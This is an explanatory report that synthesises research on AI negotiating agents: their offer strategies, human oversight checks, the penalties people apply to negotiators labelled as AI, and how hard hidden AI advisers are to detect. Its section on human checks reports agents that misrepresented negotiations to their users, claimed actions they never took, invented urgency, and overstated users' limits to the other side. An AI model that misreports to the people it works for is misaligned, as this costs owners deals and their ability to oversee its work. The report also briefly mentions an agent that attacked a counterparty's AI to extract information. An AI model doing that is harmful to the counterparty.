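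The results are more relevant to a remedy that Davidson and colleagues favor, which is to give several independent groups access to the most capable systems. In Project Deal, the price advantage almost disappeared when both sides had Opus. A board that wanted protection from its own executives could apply this remedy by insisting on access to the same internal model before negotiating with them.

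## Finding where an AI negotiator gains and loses ground

Several studies have followed negotiations offer by offer to find where an AI gains and loses ground, which an average such as GPT-5's 60% against business students doesn't show. Knowing the weak step can help an owner fix it or a counterparty exploit it. These studies put AI on both sides, often two copies of the same model, so they are better evidence of an AI's habits than of what it would win from a person.

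### Preparation

An AI can prepare thoroughly every time, which few people manage. In February 2025, MIT researchers ran an international contest in which entrants wrote instructions for AI agents, using models that OpenAI provided. The agents bargained with each other over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer, in 182,812 negotiations. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), the overall winner, NegoMate, worked out its goals, the importance of each issue and its walk-away point before every one of its nearly 400 negotiations. A company usually prepares this thoroughly for a huge deal anyway, so the advantage is probably greatest for someone with hundreds of small ones.

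AI negotiators also do better when they can consult their owner. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games with eight models: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and three versions of Alibaba's Qwen (3.6 Plus, 3.7 Plus and 3.8 Flash). In one version, each agent got a written description of what its owner wanted and then negotiated alone. In the other, one agent could consult its owner, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, before and during the talks, and needed the owner's consent to close a deal. The agents that could consult an owner earned 13.7% more on average.

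A conversation before the talks produced about half of that gain (7.0%). A user who answered everything with phrases like "I'll leave it to you" produced none. The gain looks more like the result of coaching. It can't have come from knowing more about the owner's preferences, because the agents without a user already had a full account of them. Part of it may come from giving a weaker model a stronger one's advice, since Haiku 4.5 gained 19.0% while GPT-5.6 Terra, which consulted another copy of itself, gained 9.6%. Sonnet 5 gained only 1.7%, which could be chance.

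### The opening offer

In the same games, agents that opened with more ambitious offers tended to earn more. The typical correlation between opening offer and payout was 0.39 (0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one), compared with 0.18 between conceding in small steps and payout.

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found a similar pull in a more complicated deal. They had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate a car purchase with ten terms, including price, delivery date, warranty and trade-in allowance. Each agent had its own randomly drawn priorities. In 123 sedan trials, the final price followed the first price either side named and depended only weakly on how high a priority price was for the buyer or seller. A seller that gives price a high priority should concede other terms to get a higher price, but these agents seem to have adjusted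 from the first number instead.

Older and smaller models made a worse mistake by revealing their limits. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini in 100 house sales between copies of each model. The seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000, but each knew only its own limit. Pairs of people with the same instructions typically settled at $230,000, an even split. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000, o4-mini at $226,300 and GPT-4.1-nano at $228,500. The AI sellers often disclosed their minimum price early, although their instructions forbade it.

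Shah and colleagues also criticize the AI buyers, whose offers centered on $225,000, for failing to judge how much room there was to negotiate. That seems unfair, because a buyer can't do better than the seller's lowest price, and it was the sellers who bargained badly.

The researchers then made each side stronger or weaker by changing its alternatives and deadlines. The table shows the typical price when the agents also had a description of the house and of nearby sales.

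| Scenario | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | $232,500 | $235,000 | $225,000 | $226,300 |
| Weak seller | $232,500 | $235,000 | $225,000 | $235,000 |
| Strong buyer | $230,000 | $235,000 | $225,000 | $235,000 |
| Weak buyer | $233,800 | $235,000 | $225,000 | $233,800 |
| Both strong | $230,000 | $233,800 | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| Both weak | $233,800 | $235,000 | $225,000 | $225,000 |

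A bargainer can be right to ignore an alternative it would never take, but o4-mini's prices moved in the wrong direction, selling for nearly $9,000 more when the seller was weak than when it was strong. The background description mattered more than leverage did for GPT-4.1-mini. Without the description, it settled at $225,000 in all six scenarios.

Shah and colleagues conclude that better models don't bargain better, but four small models from 2024 and 2025 can't establish that. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested much newer ones. Their ten models were GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.7. In one game, two copies of a model haggled over a single item, and some pairs knew both the seller's cost and the buyer's value. The result could depend heavily on who started:

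| Model and length of talks | Seller's share when the seller starts | Seller's share when the buyer starts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, two messages | 97.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.1, six messages | 74.5% | 32.6% |
| Grok 4.7, six messages | 98.7% | 17.4% |

Erdogan and colleagues call this a first-mover advantage, but the side that started also made the last offer, because the final message could only accept or reject. Delay carried no penalty, so a purely rational starter could hold out until its last offer and then claim almost all the gains. Grok 4.7's results come close to that, but GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 split the gains fairly evenly when they had six messages. Few real negotiations have a fixed final message, so the advantage of starting is probably smaller outside the laboratory.

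### Reading the other side

AI negotiators are good at working out what the other side wants but have been much worse at profiting from it. Cosentino and colleagues gave some of their agents a list of the other side's priorities, ranked as critical, important or flexible, and ran 100 trials in each condition. Another language model read the agents' private reasoning and checked which priorities they had identified. By the middle of the talks, more than about 70% of the informed buyers' statements about the seller's priorities were right. These buyers had the list in front of them, so that is not very impressive, but agents without the list also did better than chance.

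The table shows how each side did in the final deal, where 0 is as bad as walking away and 1 is that side's ideal contract.

| Who had the list | Buyer's result | Seller's result | Talks without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Knowing what the buyer wanted did not help the seller. When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained and the seller lost. The seller's drop of 0.044 is small enough that it could be chance, and it was only 0.016 when the researchers repeated the test with DeepSeek-R1. The buyer's gain was almost identical in both tests and is much more reliable. The averages appear to cover only completed deals. If failures count as zero, the informed seller falls from about 0.39 to 0.31 and the buyer hardly gains.

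Newer models seem better at using such knowledge, though they sometimes exploit it too much. In another of Erdogan and colleagues' games, two agents swapped goods that they valued differently. Some pairs knew only which goods the other side preferred, while others knew exactly how much each good was worth to the other side. In markets that gave one side more room to exploit the other, exact figures raised that side's gain with GPT-6 Sol by 11.1% of the maximum total and reduced the other side's by 22.5% of it. On a surplus of $200m, that would be $22m more for one side and $45m less for the other. Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 behaved similarly, while Sonnet 5 used the extra information to find better trades for both sides.

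Both agents had the figures in that game, so it doesn't measure how much private information helps. In the haggling game, when only one agent knew both values, it could still end up with less than its uninformed opponent if the opponent went first.

AI negotiators can also get private information by attacking the other side's AI, which helped one agent in the MIT competition claim a lot of value.

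### Concessions

Cosentino and colleagues looked at each change of offer to find out why informed sellers gained nothing. They calculated two quantities:

concession: c = Σ max(0, d_f · Δ_f)

own gain: g = (1/K) · Σ sign(θ_k) · Δ_k

In the first line, Δ_f is how far the agent's offer moved on term *f*, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The direction d_f is +1 if the agent believes the other side wants more of that term and −1 if the agent believes they want less. The sum covers every term the agent mentioned when thinking about the other side. The second line covers the agent's own K most important terms, and sign(θ_k) is +1 or −1 depending on which way the agent wants term *k* to move.

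Suppose a seller cuts the price by 0.2 because it thinks the buyer wants that, and lowers the trade-in allowance by 0.1 in return. Its concession is 0.2. If its three most important terms are price, trade-in allowance and delivery date, its own gain is (−0.2 + 0.1 + 0)/3, or about −0.03. A good bargainer would usually make a positive gain while conceding. When the agents conceded, their gains were mostly near zero or negative, and were lowest for whichever side had the list.

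This measure is a little harsh because it weights the agent's top priorities equally, so a sensible trade can score below zero. But the final contracts support the same conclusion. When the two sides wanted different options, such as the model or warranty, the buyer got its choice in 63–91% of cases. Sellers who conceded the model or the interior didn't get a noticeably higher price in return.

The instructions may have encouraged this, since they told every agent that making a deal was important. They also told informed agents never to give anything away for free, but that didn't help. Making both agents write down what they would give and ask for before each offer didn't help either. With this step, failed talks among informed agents rose from 13% to 20%, which could be chance, and the deals were no more efficient. Extra planning software had also made some weaker models in PieArena complete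 fewer deals.

Tough bargaining can also fail. In the MIT competition, agents with warm instructions closed more deals and generally created and claimed more value. Dominant agents could get strong terms when they reached a deal, but more of their talks collapsed. One agent was told to win by ruthless tactics, and it struggled to claim value because so many opponents walked away. Another, "Therapist 2.0", was told to build rapport above all else and then use what it had learned to get "every drop of value" from the deal. It did well on both counts.

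The entrants chose their own instructions, so people who wrote warm ones may also have written better instructions in other ways. Warmth may also matter less in a lopsided deal. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that a party with very poor alternatives may stay at the table even if the other side is cold. The best mix of warmth and dominance is still unknown. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, suggest that warmth may help most early on, while the sides are building trust, and dominance near the end. They propose experiments to test this and warn that results may differ between models.

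Newer models can be firm. GPT-5.1, negotiating with another copy of itself, once described a counteroffer as "more balanced" when it raised its own share from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other copy objected, and they settled on a fairer split. In Pan and colleagues' games, agents with a user made smaller concessions and held out longer, averaging 5.0 offers compared with 2.9 for agents without one. This helped mostly when price or money was the main issue. In the two games where players divided several kinds of goods, having a user made no significant difference to the payout, presumably because being stubborn doesn't reveal which trades would help both sides.

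### Closing the deal

Some models accept deals that are worse than no deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, every agent was instructed to reject such deals, but the weakest models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-14B) accepted them in 19.2% of negotiations. The middle tier (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-32B) did so in only 0.6%, and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max never did.

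Better models have not eliminated the problem. Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 model, tried to accept a losing offer in 8.9% of Erdogan and colleagues' haggling games when it knew only its own value or cost, and in 5.6% when it also knew whether a profitable deal existed. It never did so when it knew both sides' figures. This is odd, because an agent needs only its own figure to tell whether an offer would lose money.

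The strongest models can also lose a lot by asking for too much. In a sealed auction, Erdogan and colleagues had three buyers and three sellers each name one price, with no chance to revise it as they could in ordinary talks. Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 94.6% of the possible gains when they knew only the order of everyone's values, but 64.1% when they knew the exact values. With that knowledge, sellers asked for more and buyers offered less, so trades that would have helped both never happened.

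AI agents also take longer to agree than theory predicts. The agents in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* averaged 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 for fully rational players, and the top models averaged 3.25. Under the study's assumptions about how much value is lost to delay, the agents lost about a third of the available surplus. In practice, a round between two AI agents takes seconds, so the loss would be tiny unless a person has to approve every offer.

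### What a human check can fix

A person can catch a losing deal by comparing the offer with the reservation price before anyone accepts. In the supply-contract study, each unit cost the seller 30 to make, so a payment below 1,800 for 60 units would lose money. The buyer's calculation is harder because its profit depends on how many units it expects to sell. Ordinary software could do both calculations, and *When LLM Agents Negotiate* recommends an automatic profit check for weaker models. A second language model is a less dependable supervisor. Anthropic found that the AI chief executive of its shop had many of the same weaknesses as the shopkeeper.

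The person can also withhold the real reservation price from the agent. An agent that has only a target price, and must ask before going below it, can't reveal the true limit by mistake or under attack. But it may turn down an acceptable offer unless it checks back often, which brings back the delay.

Opening offers and concessions are also easy to review. A person can set the opening price from an independent valuation before the other side names a figure, and can ask what the agent got in return for each concession. Asking this about the car sales would have revealed that the sellers were giving up the model and the interior for nothing. Finding a trade that neither agent has proposed is harder, and probably requires someone who knows the business well.

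All this depends on the person seeing the real offers. In Pan and colleagues' study, 14.3% of agents with a user misreported the negotiation to the user, claimed to have done something they hadn't, or invented a reason to hurry. One agent urged its user to accept because the seller would not lower the price, although the seller had never said so. The rate was 50.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 16.3% for the newer Sonnet 5 and 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. A language model counted these cases, so the exact figures may be off. The behavior didn't raise payouts. Similarly, when Zhu and colleagues measured lying in PieArena, it was associated with only slightly larger shares.

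The agents also misrepresented their users to the other side. One user called a price a strong target and warned the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent told the other side that the price was "non-negotiable". Agents with a user turned a preference into a fixed demand like this in 17% of negotiations, compared with 3% for agents on their own. The owner could lose a worthwhile deal this way, and would find out why only by reading the actual messages rather than the agent's summary.

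An executive who negotiates in person and uses an AI only as an adviser hears the other side's offers directly, so there is less danger of the AI misreporting them. False urgency is still a danger, because an AI that falsely says the other side is about to walk away can push the executive into a concession nobody asked for.

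## How people treat a negotiator they believe is AI

An AI agent that negotiates directly with people can get worse terms simply because they know it is an AI. In most experiments, people offer less to an AI than to a person in the same position. It is much less clear whether they also demand better offers from an AI than from a person, and in some studies they accept a poor deal from an AI more readily.

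### The same players under different labels

The best test of how people treat a negotiator they believe is AI used only human players. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) studied 2,234 people in the United States who bargained online in groups of three. Each player was randomly labelled "Human" or "AI" on the other two players' screens and could not see their own label. The players labelled "AI" therefore got different results only because others treated them differently.

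In each round, the group had 12 points to divide. Players could not chat. They proposed splits by clicking on a grid, and any two of them could close a deal by staying on the same split for ten seconds. The third could join them or get nothing. A point was worth 25.5p at the start of a round and lost value steadily, reaching zero after two minutes. Groups kept the same members and labels for ten rounds, and one randomly chosen round set each player's bonus.

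The table covers the groups that contained both labels.

| | "Human" players | "AI" players |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff per round | £0.879 | £0.725 |
| Rounds in which the player was part of the deal | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average payoff in those rounds | £0.996 | £0.873 |

The "AI" players earned about 18% less. Some of the gap came from being left out and some from getting worse terms. To separate the two, Godazgar and colleagues multiplied the difference in each by the average of the other:

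exclusion: (0.882 − 0.835) × £0.935 = £0.044

terms: (£0.996 − £0.873) × 0.859 = £0.106

Worse terms therefore account for 71% of the gap and exclusion for 29%. (The total is £0.150 rather than £0.154 because this calculation gives every round equal weight.)

"AI" players got worse terms from the opening offer onward. "Human" players who faced one opponent of each kind offered 3.33 points to the "Human" and 2.39 to the "AI". The "AI" players also earned about 12p less in deals that included all three players, so requiring everyone to agree would not have protected them.

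The 18% figure compares "AI" players with "Human" players in the same groups, who gained partly at the "AI" players' expense. For someone deciding whether to send an AI to bargain with two people, the more relevant comparison is between players who faced two "Human" opponents. Those labelled "Human" averaged £0.805 and those labelled "AI" averaged £0.659, which is also a drop of 18%. The drop was about 14% against one opponent of each kind and 12% against two "AI" opponents. The penalty may shrink as AI negotiators become more common, though the differences between these three figures could be chance.

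Many companies would present their AI as a delegate rather than an independent agent. Half the groups read that "AI" players were autonomous agents, and the other half read that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI. The penalty for "AI" players was £0.160 with the autonomous description and £0.148 with the delegate description. The best estimate is that the description hardly matters, but the data can't rule out that calling the AI a delegate cuts the penalty nearly in half.

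The gap did not clearly narrow over the ten rounds, even though the "AI" players were behaving exactly like people. It also doesn't seem to reflect a general dislike of AI negotiators, since players averaged 4.1 on a six-point scale when asked afterwards whether they would delegate their own future negotiations to AI.

Two features of the experiment affect how far the 18% applies to a real AI. Godazgar and colleagues excluded players who couldn't recall their opponents' labels, so the figure describes people who noticed the labels. The "AI" players also didn't know how others saw them and had no reason to hold out for more, but a real AI negotiator could expect low offers and refuse them.

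### Smaller offers to a real model

The Osaka experiment by Fu and colleagues found a smaller penalty with a real AI, GPT-5.4. The experiment had three versions, with 26 people in each. In the first, people played each other. In the other two they played GPT-5.4, whose points benefited nobody in one version and could become another participant's pay in the other.

| | Another person | GPT-5.4, benefiting nobody | GPT-5.4, possibly benefiting a person |
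|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer to the opponent, out of 100 | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Offers of exactly 50, out of 130 | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Share of the opponent's unfair opening offers that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |

An offer below 50 counts as unfair here. After allowing for differences between participants, people offered GPT-5.4 about 3.8 points less than they offered a person. Because there were so few participants, the true difference could be from about one to seven points.

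Even the offers to GPT-5.4 were generous by the standards of bargaining theory. If nobody had agreed by the third and final offer, the first player could demand all 100 points, which the two delays would reduce to 36. The second player could prevent that by offering 60 one stage earlier, which would also be worth 36 to the first player. The second player would keep 40, worth only 16 to them after the delay. A purely selfish first player could therefore open by offering 16 and expect a purely selfish opponent to accept. People bargained with the AI much as they did with each other, offering it about 22 points more than this minimum, compared with nearly 26 more for a person.

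People had little reason to make GPT-5.4 more generous offers, since it accepted 83% of the unfair opening offers it received when its points benefited nobody. People who faced GPT-5.4 also reported less anger and disappointment than those who faced a person.

People were more willing to accept the AI's offers when someone might benefit from its points, but they didn't make more generous offers themselves. Fu and colleagues suggest that the proposer's strong position outweighed any concern for the beneficiary, while a responder had to consider how a refusal would affect someone else. Some participants may also have accepted more offers because they wrongly thought they had a stake in their own opponent's points, although most said they understood the rule.

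This third version looks the most realistic, because a company's AI always bargains for someone. But in the Osaka experiment the beneficiary was another participant, and an investor might feel less sympathy for the shareholders of a frontier AI developer.

### Accepting and refusing an AI's offers

Earlier experiments mostly used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other accepts it or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Their results conflict on how people treat an AI player.

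*For What It's Worth* (Erlei, Das and colleagues, 2022) reports the strongest aversion to AI negotiators, in an experiment with 480 participants. Before receiving an offer, each recipient chose whether it would come from a person, a person with an AI adviser, or an autonomous AI acting for a person who did nothing. Most chose a person, and they demanded more money to accept a deal with the autonomous AI. Even recipients whose own predictions implied that they would earn more from the AI overwhelmingly avoided it.

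Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (2024), in *Ultimatum Bargaining*, found almost the opposite. People generally treated human and algorithmic opponents the same way, whether the algorithm imitated people, tried to maximize its gains or was left unexplained. As in Osaka, it mattered whether a person benefited, and people were more willing to give up money when someone did.

According to Fu and colleagues, Borthakur, Diep and Plaks (2025) found that people rejected offers that gave them the smaller share more often when an AI made them, but rejected offers that gave them the larger share less often. An experiment by Vijayakumar, Yang and DeFranza had the opposite result for a low offer. When people were offered 10 cents of a dollar, 49.2% accepted if the offer seemed to come from an AI, compared with 37.5% if it came from a person, the news site TechRound reports. The researchers think people see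 AI as guided by reason and other people as guided by emotion, an explanation Whitehead also reports in *People act more rationally when they think they are dealing with AI*.

Studies of shoppers fit that second result better. *Bad News?* (Garvey, Kim and Duhachek, 2022) concludes that consumers resist unfavorable treatment less when it comes from an AI, and give an AI less credit for treating them well. *Bargaining with algorithms* (Shen and Jin, 2024) reports five studies covering sales to consumers, between businesses and between individuals. People's counteroffers stayed closer to an algorithm's price than to a person's, because they thought the algorithm was precise and knew the market. Casting doubt on the AI's accuracy weakened the effect.

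The evidence on how people treat an AI is more consistent when the person holds the initiative. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, tested 3,552 people and found less fairness, trust and cooperation in two-player games when a language model was involved. Godazgar and colleagues cite a 2026 meta-analysis (a study that pools results from many others) that found people are generally less generous and cooperative towards AI.

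One explanation that fits many of these results is that many people feel little guilt about taking money from a machine, so they offer it less. They may also feel less insulted by a machine's low offer and so be more willing to accept it. In the second half of the Osaka experiment, people were significantly more likely to accept an unfair offer from GPT-5.4 than from a person. Borthakur and colleagues' result doesn't fit this explanation, and Erlei and colleagues' result doesn't fit it well. However, Erlei and colleagues' participants could choose whom to bargain with, and people may dislike choosing a machine more than they dislike a particular offer from one.

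If the explanation is roughly right, a company whose AI has to bargain openly as an AI should have it make the first offer. People seem to be least generous when they propose terms to an AI, and an opening price from an algorithm may carry extra authority. No experiment here tested this advice directly.

### How a penalty and an advantage can coexist

In PieArena, GPT-5 took about 60% of the surplus on a property from students who knew they were facing a chatbot. That doesn't contradict the label experiment. A label penalty depends on what the counterparty believes it is facing, and a skill advantage depends on how well the negotiator actually bargains. A negotiator can have both, as in this example with invented shares of the surplus:

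| Who bargains | Counterparty thinks it's a person | Counterparty thinks it's an AI |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 50% | 45% |
| An AI | 65% | 60% |

Here the AI label subtracts five points and the AI's skill adds fifteen, so the AI still comes out well ahead. The label experiment compared the two cells in the top row. PieArena's price case measured only the bottom-right cell, an AI that people knew was an AI. The Osaka experiment compared that cell with the top-left one, so its result combines the effects of label and skill. Cicero's Diplomacy league games belong in the bottom-left cell because its opponents thought it was a person. None of these studies tested all four cells in one game, which is needed to measure both effects properly.

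GPT-5's 60% already includes any loss caused by the label, so subtracting the 18% would count that loss twice.

The two percentages also measure different things. The 18% is a shortfall in money compared with other players, and it includes rounds in which a player got nothing and value the group lost through delay. The 60% is a share of the surplus in two-sided deals that closed. The experiments give no basis for lowering the 60% by 18 percentage points, to 42%, or by 18% of itself, to about 49%.

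The penalty may also change with the AI's behavior. The label experiment had no conversation, so its "AI" players couldn't reassure anyone or explain an offer. A good language model could do both, which might shrink the penalty, though one that pushes hard might increase it. Godazgar and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues in which language-model agents avoided the usual penalty when they acted fairly, but not when they acted selfishly. An owner who wants the AI to take more than half might therefore still face the penalty.

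An AI adviser that stays out of sight avoids the label for as long as nobody suspects it is there.

### Small stakes and professional negotiators

The stakes in these experiments were small, and someone who refuses 10 cents in protest gives up almost nothing. The largest possible bonus in the label experiment was £3.06. In Osaka a point was worth 40 yen, so the average cut of 3.5 points in offers to GPT-5.4 came to 140 yen, or roughly a dollar.

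Aversion to AI offers should matter less in a large deal, because a professional would struggle to justify refusing good terms on principle. In the example of the division with a surplus of $200m, a seller who rejected an offer of 40% of the surplus because it came from a machine would give up $80m and have to explain why to the shareholders. The review that Zhu and colleagues cite found little effect from the size of payments, but it doesn't settle this because laboratory payments are tiny compared with $80m.

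The penalty on offers to an AI might also shrink when the human is a professional negotiator. Much of the penalty arises because people are less generous to a machine than to each other, and someone bargaining on behalf of an employer probably shows less of that generosity to anyone. But a professional also risks very little by opening with a low offer. Language models have a reputation for being agreeable, and a buyer who expects the AI to give in easily has good reason to start low.

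Professionals' beliefs about the AI may matter more than the label itself. Shen and Jin's results suggest this, as do the bigger discounts that suppliers on Alibaba's wholesale platform gave buyers who signaled that their AI was smart. A frontier developer's agent would start with a better reputation for competence than almost any other, which could offset some or all of the penalty.

Trust could matter more to an investor who will sit on a developer's board for years than to a supplier making a single sale of shopping carts. In a study by Sondern, Arnholz and Hertel (2025), described by Fu and colleagues, people who imagined negotiating a job offer expected to trust an AI less than a person and to feel worse about the result. Giving the AI an avatar didn't help. Attitudes also vary by country, and the two main experiments covered only the United States and Japan.

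A penalty of zero to four points of the surplus, or up to $8m on $200m, seems plausible for a two-sided deal between professionals. This range is a judgment rather than a measured result. Opening offers in Osaka were cut by 3.5 points, and final terms usually differ by less than opening offers do. In the label experiment, players who closed a deal with one partner and left out the third player kept only about 0.2 points more out of 12 when the partner was labeled "AI" than when the partner was labeled "Human", a difference that could be chance.

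An AI negotiator risks more when the other side can choose between partners. "Human" players who faced one "Human" and one "AI" opponent made 62.9% of their two-player deals with the "Human". An investor choosing among several AI companies is in a similar position, and might not agree to meet again with a company that sends software to the first meeting.

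## Detecting and discounting a hidden AI adviser

A person who negotiates with help from a hidden AI adviser avoids the label penalty that Godazgar and colleagues measured, and gives the counterparty little evidence of the adviser. The counterparty can look at the person's writing style, response speed and preparation and, over many deals, the terms their company tends to get.

### What the other side can observe

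Researchers have studied wording more than any other sign. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 recent studies of how well people distinguish AI-made text, images and voices from human ones. Seventeen of them, with 2,285 participants, did not confidently show that people do better than chance. In one study of typed conversations, people were right 85% of the time if they knew beforehand that their partner might be an AI, and 52% if they didn't. That study had only 21 participants, but its result is consistent with the Diplomacy games in which opponents who hadn't been warned took the AI Cicero for a person.

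Practice seems to help people recognize AI-written text more than training does. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%. *Beyond Detection* (2026) describes a result from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), in which five people who often used chatbots for writing misjudged just 1 of 300 articles by majority vote, and paraphrasing the text didn't fool them. A counterparty could put someone like that on its team. But those readers judged whole articles, and a negotiator who takes an AI's advice and then writes the email personally gives them no AI-written text to judge.

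Detection software has the same problem. The detector in *SnapJudge* (2026) caught 90–100% of peer reviews that a language model had written, but flagged at most 3% of human-written reviews that a model had polished. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of published abstracts, and two commercial detectors flagged between 38% and 80% of the results. The rates probably differ because the first study used stricter settings and the second involved heavier rewriting. When Karr and colleagues ran the AI-written versions through a program designed to disguise AI text, the detectors flagged fewer than 4%.

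Polished human writing can also cause detection errors. *Style as a Confound* (2026) found that professional human editing can change a detector's scores. This matters in a large deal because lawyers edit most of the documents.

Karr and colleagues point out that detection software picks up traces of a model in the text but can't show who had the ideas. Even a perfect detector of AI wording could therefore flag a negotiator who only wanted better grammar and miss one who used an opening price and a plan of concessions that an AI worked out.

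Speed and preparation are even weaker signs. A negotiator who prices a seven-issue package within a minute might have a model, or might have a good spreadsheet and a colleague's help. Anyone who wants to hide a model can wait before answering. Fortune (2025) reports that business school students now rehearse negotiations with AI, so thorough preparation may only reflect that training.

The most suspicious sign would be a series of offers that land just inside the counterparty's secret limit. These would suggest that the side making them is estimating the limit very well, but a leak would produce the same pattern.

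### How little one deal reveals

A single deal's result is poor evidence of a hidden AI adviser because results vary so much anyway. Zhu and colleagues' confidence interval for GPT-5's 60.3% share in PieArena implies a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points between deals. Results also vary widely when nobody has an AI. In *Examining the Role of Gender in Reactions to AI-Augmentation in Negotiation* (Bahmani, 2026), business students who negotiated a technology deal with each other averaged 106 out of a possible 160 points, with a standard deviation of 25.

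Suppose that unaided negotiators average 50% of the surplus, that those with a hidden adviser average 60.3%, and that both vary by 18 points in a bell curve. The counterparty thinks there is a 30% chance that the other side has an adviser. If the other side then takes a share of x%, the odds change by a factor of

exp{ [(x − 50)² − (x − 60.3)²] / (2 × 18²) }

For x = 60.3 this is about 1.18, which raises the odds from 0.43 to 0.50 and the probability from 30% to 34%. Even if the other side takes 70%, the probability only reaches 41%.

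Under the same assumptions, a counterparty would need about 19 deals to have an 80% chance of spotting the adviser with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the adviser adds only three points, the middle guess for a private model against a good public one, the counterparty would need more than 200 deals.

Real counterparties would struggle to detect a hidden AI adviser, because they can't calculate the other side's share, and a company that always gets good terms may just have good alternatives. Even in Project Deal, where Anthropic showed people their results from all four markets, those with the weaker model mostly didn't notice their disadvantage.

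### Suspicion without detection

A counterparty can discount a hidden AI adviser, by trusting, offering or conceding less, without detecting it. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, found something similar in applications to an American master's program that banned AI-written essays. The school didn't run detection software, but in 2023 and 2024 each essay that was probably AI-written was associated with a drop of about 1.5 percentage points in the applicant's chance of admission, after the researchers adjusted for many other differences between applicants.

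Isley and colleagues then asked admissions officers to judge essays directly. Given one AI essay and one human essay, the officers would have been more suspicious of the AI essay about 70% of the time. They also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for the essays' quality and for whether AI had written them. An honest writer who sounded like a chatbot could therefore lose marks too. Unlike a negotiator, the officers had a ban on AI as a reason to penalize suspected use, but suspicion could work in much the same way in a negotiation.

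A general warning can also lower trust without improving detection, as happened in an experiment by Köbis and Mossink cited in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026).

Bahmani tested how suspecting that a counterpart has AI help affects negotiators. Some students heard that their human counterpart had trained with AI bots and might have an AI coach, though none did. Hearing this had no overall effect on first offers or final scores. But women who heard it scored 94 on average, compared with 112 for women who didn't, and made less ambitious first offers. Men's results barely changed. The difference among women only just reached statistical significance, and the standard errors imply that each group had just 16 women, so it may not replicate.

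If it does hold up, suspicion can help the suspected side. A negotiator who thinks the other side has an AI should be slower to believe that side's claims, but has no reason to ask for less.

### The company-purchase problem

Discounting can prevent a deal entirely when the other side knows more about what is for sale. The standard example comes from Samuelson and Bazerman's *The winner's curse in bilateral negotiations* (1984). Thaler's *The Winner's Curse* (1988) reprints the problem and the results.

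A buyer wants to acquire a company whose value depends on an oil exploration project. Under its current owners, each share is worth between $0 and $100, with every value equally likely. Only the owners know the exact value. The company would be worth 50% more to the buyer. The buyer makes one offer, and the owners accept if it at least matches what the shares are worth to them.

A buyer who offers $60 a share loses money on average, because the owners accept only when the shares are worth $60 or less to them. In those cases the shares are worth an average of $30 to the owners and $45 to the buyer. Most people expect the offer to make money because they use the averages over all cases, which are $50 for the owners and $75 for the buyer.

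The same thing happens with any offer b. The owners accept only when the value lies between 0 and b, which averages b/2. The shares are then worth 1.5 × b/2, or 0.75b, to the buyer, who loses a quarter of the price on average. Since the owners accept with probability b/100, the buyer's expected result is

(b/100) × (0.75b − b) = −b²/400

An offer of $60 loses the buyer $9 a share on average. The buyer's best choice is to offer nothing, even though a sale would create value whatever share price the oil project produced. The owners' better information also hurts them, because they can't sell to a buyer who understands the problem.

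A developer that others know to be better informed faces this danger. If its private model can estimate the value of what it is selling much better than the buyer can, the buyer should treat the developer's willingness to sell as bad news. If the developer wants to buy a start-up, the owner should wonder what the developer has learned from the model that the owner has missed.

Better talk alone doesn't cause this. Suppose both sides know that the shares are worth $60 to the owners and $90 to the buyer. An even split gives a price of $75, and owners with a brilliant adviser might get $78. The buyer still gains $12 a share and learns nothing bad about the shares from the owners' acceptance, so it has no reason to walk away. It only has to keep a good talker from changing its $90 estimate.

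A counterparty that hears "they have a better AI" can't tell whether the AI is better at arguing or at judging what a deal is worth. The holder would like everyone to believe the AI is better at arguing, but would find that hard to prove.

The problem also arises only when there is a lot of hidden information compared with the gain from trade. If the company were worth more than twice as much to the buyer as to its owners, offers would be profitable again. Offers can also be profitable if the buyer narrows the range of possible values. If accountants establish that the shares are worth between $80 and $100 to the owners, the buyer can offer $100, which the owners will always accept, and receive shares worth $135 on average.

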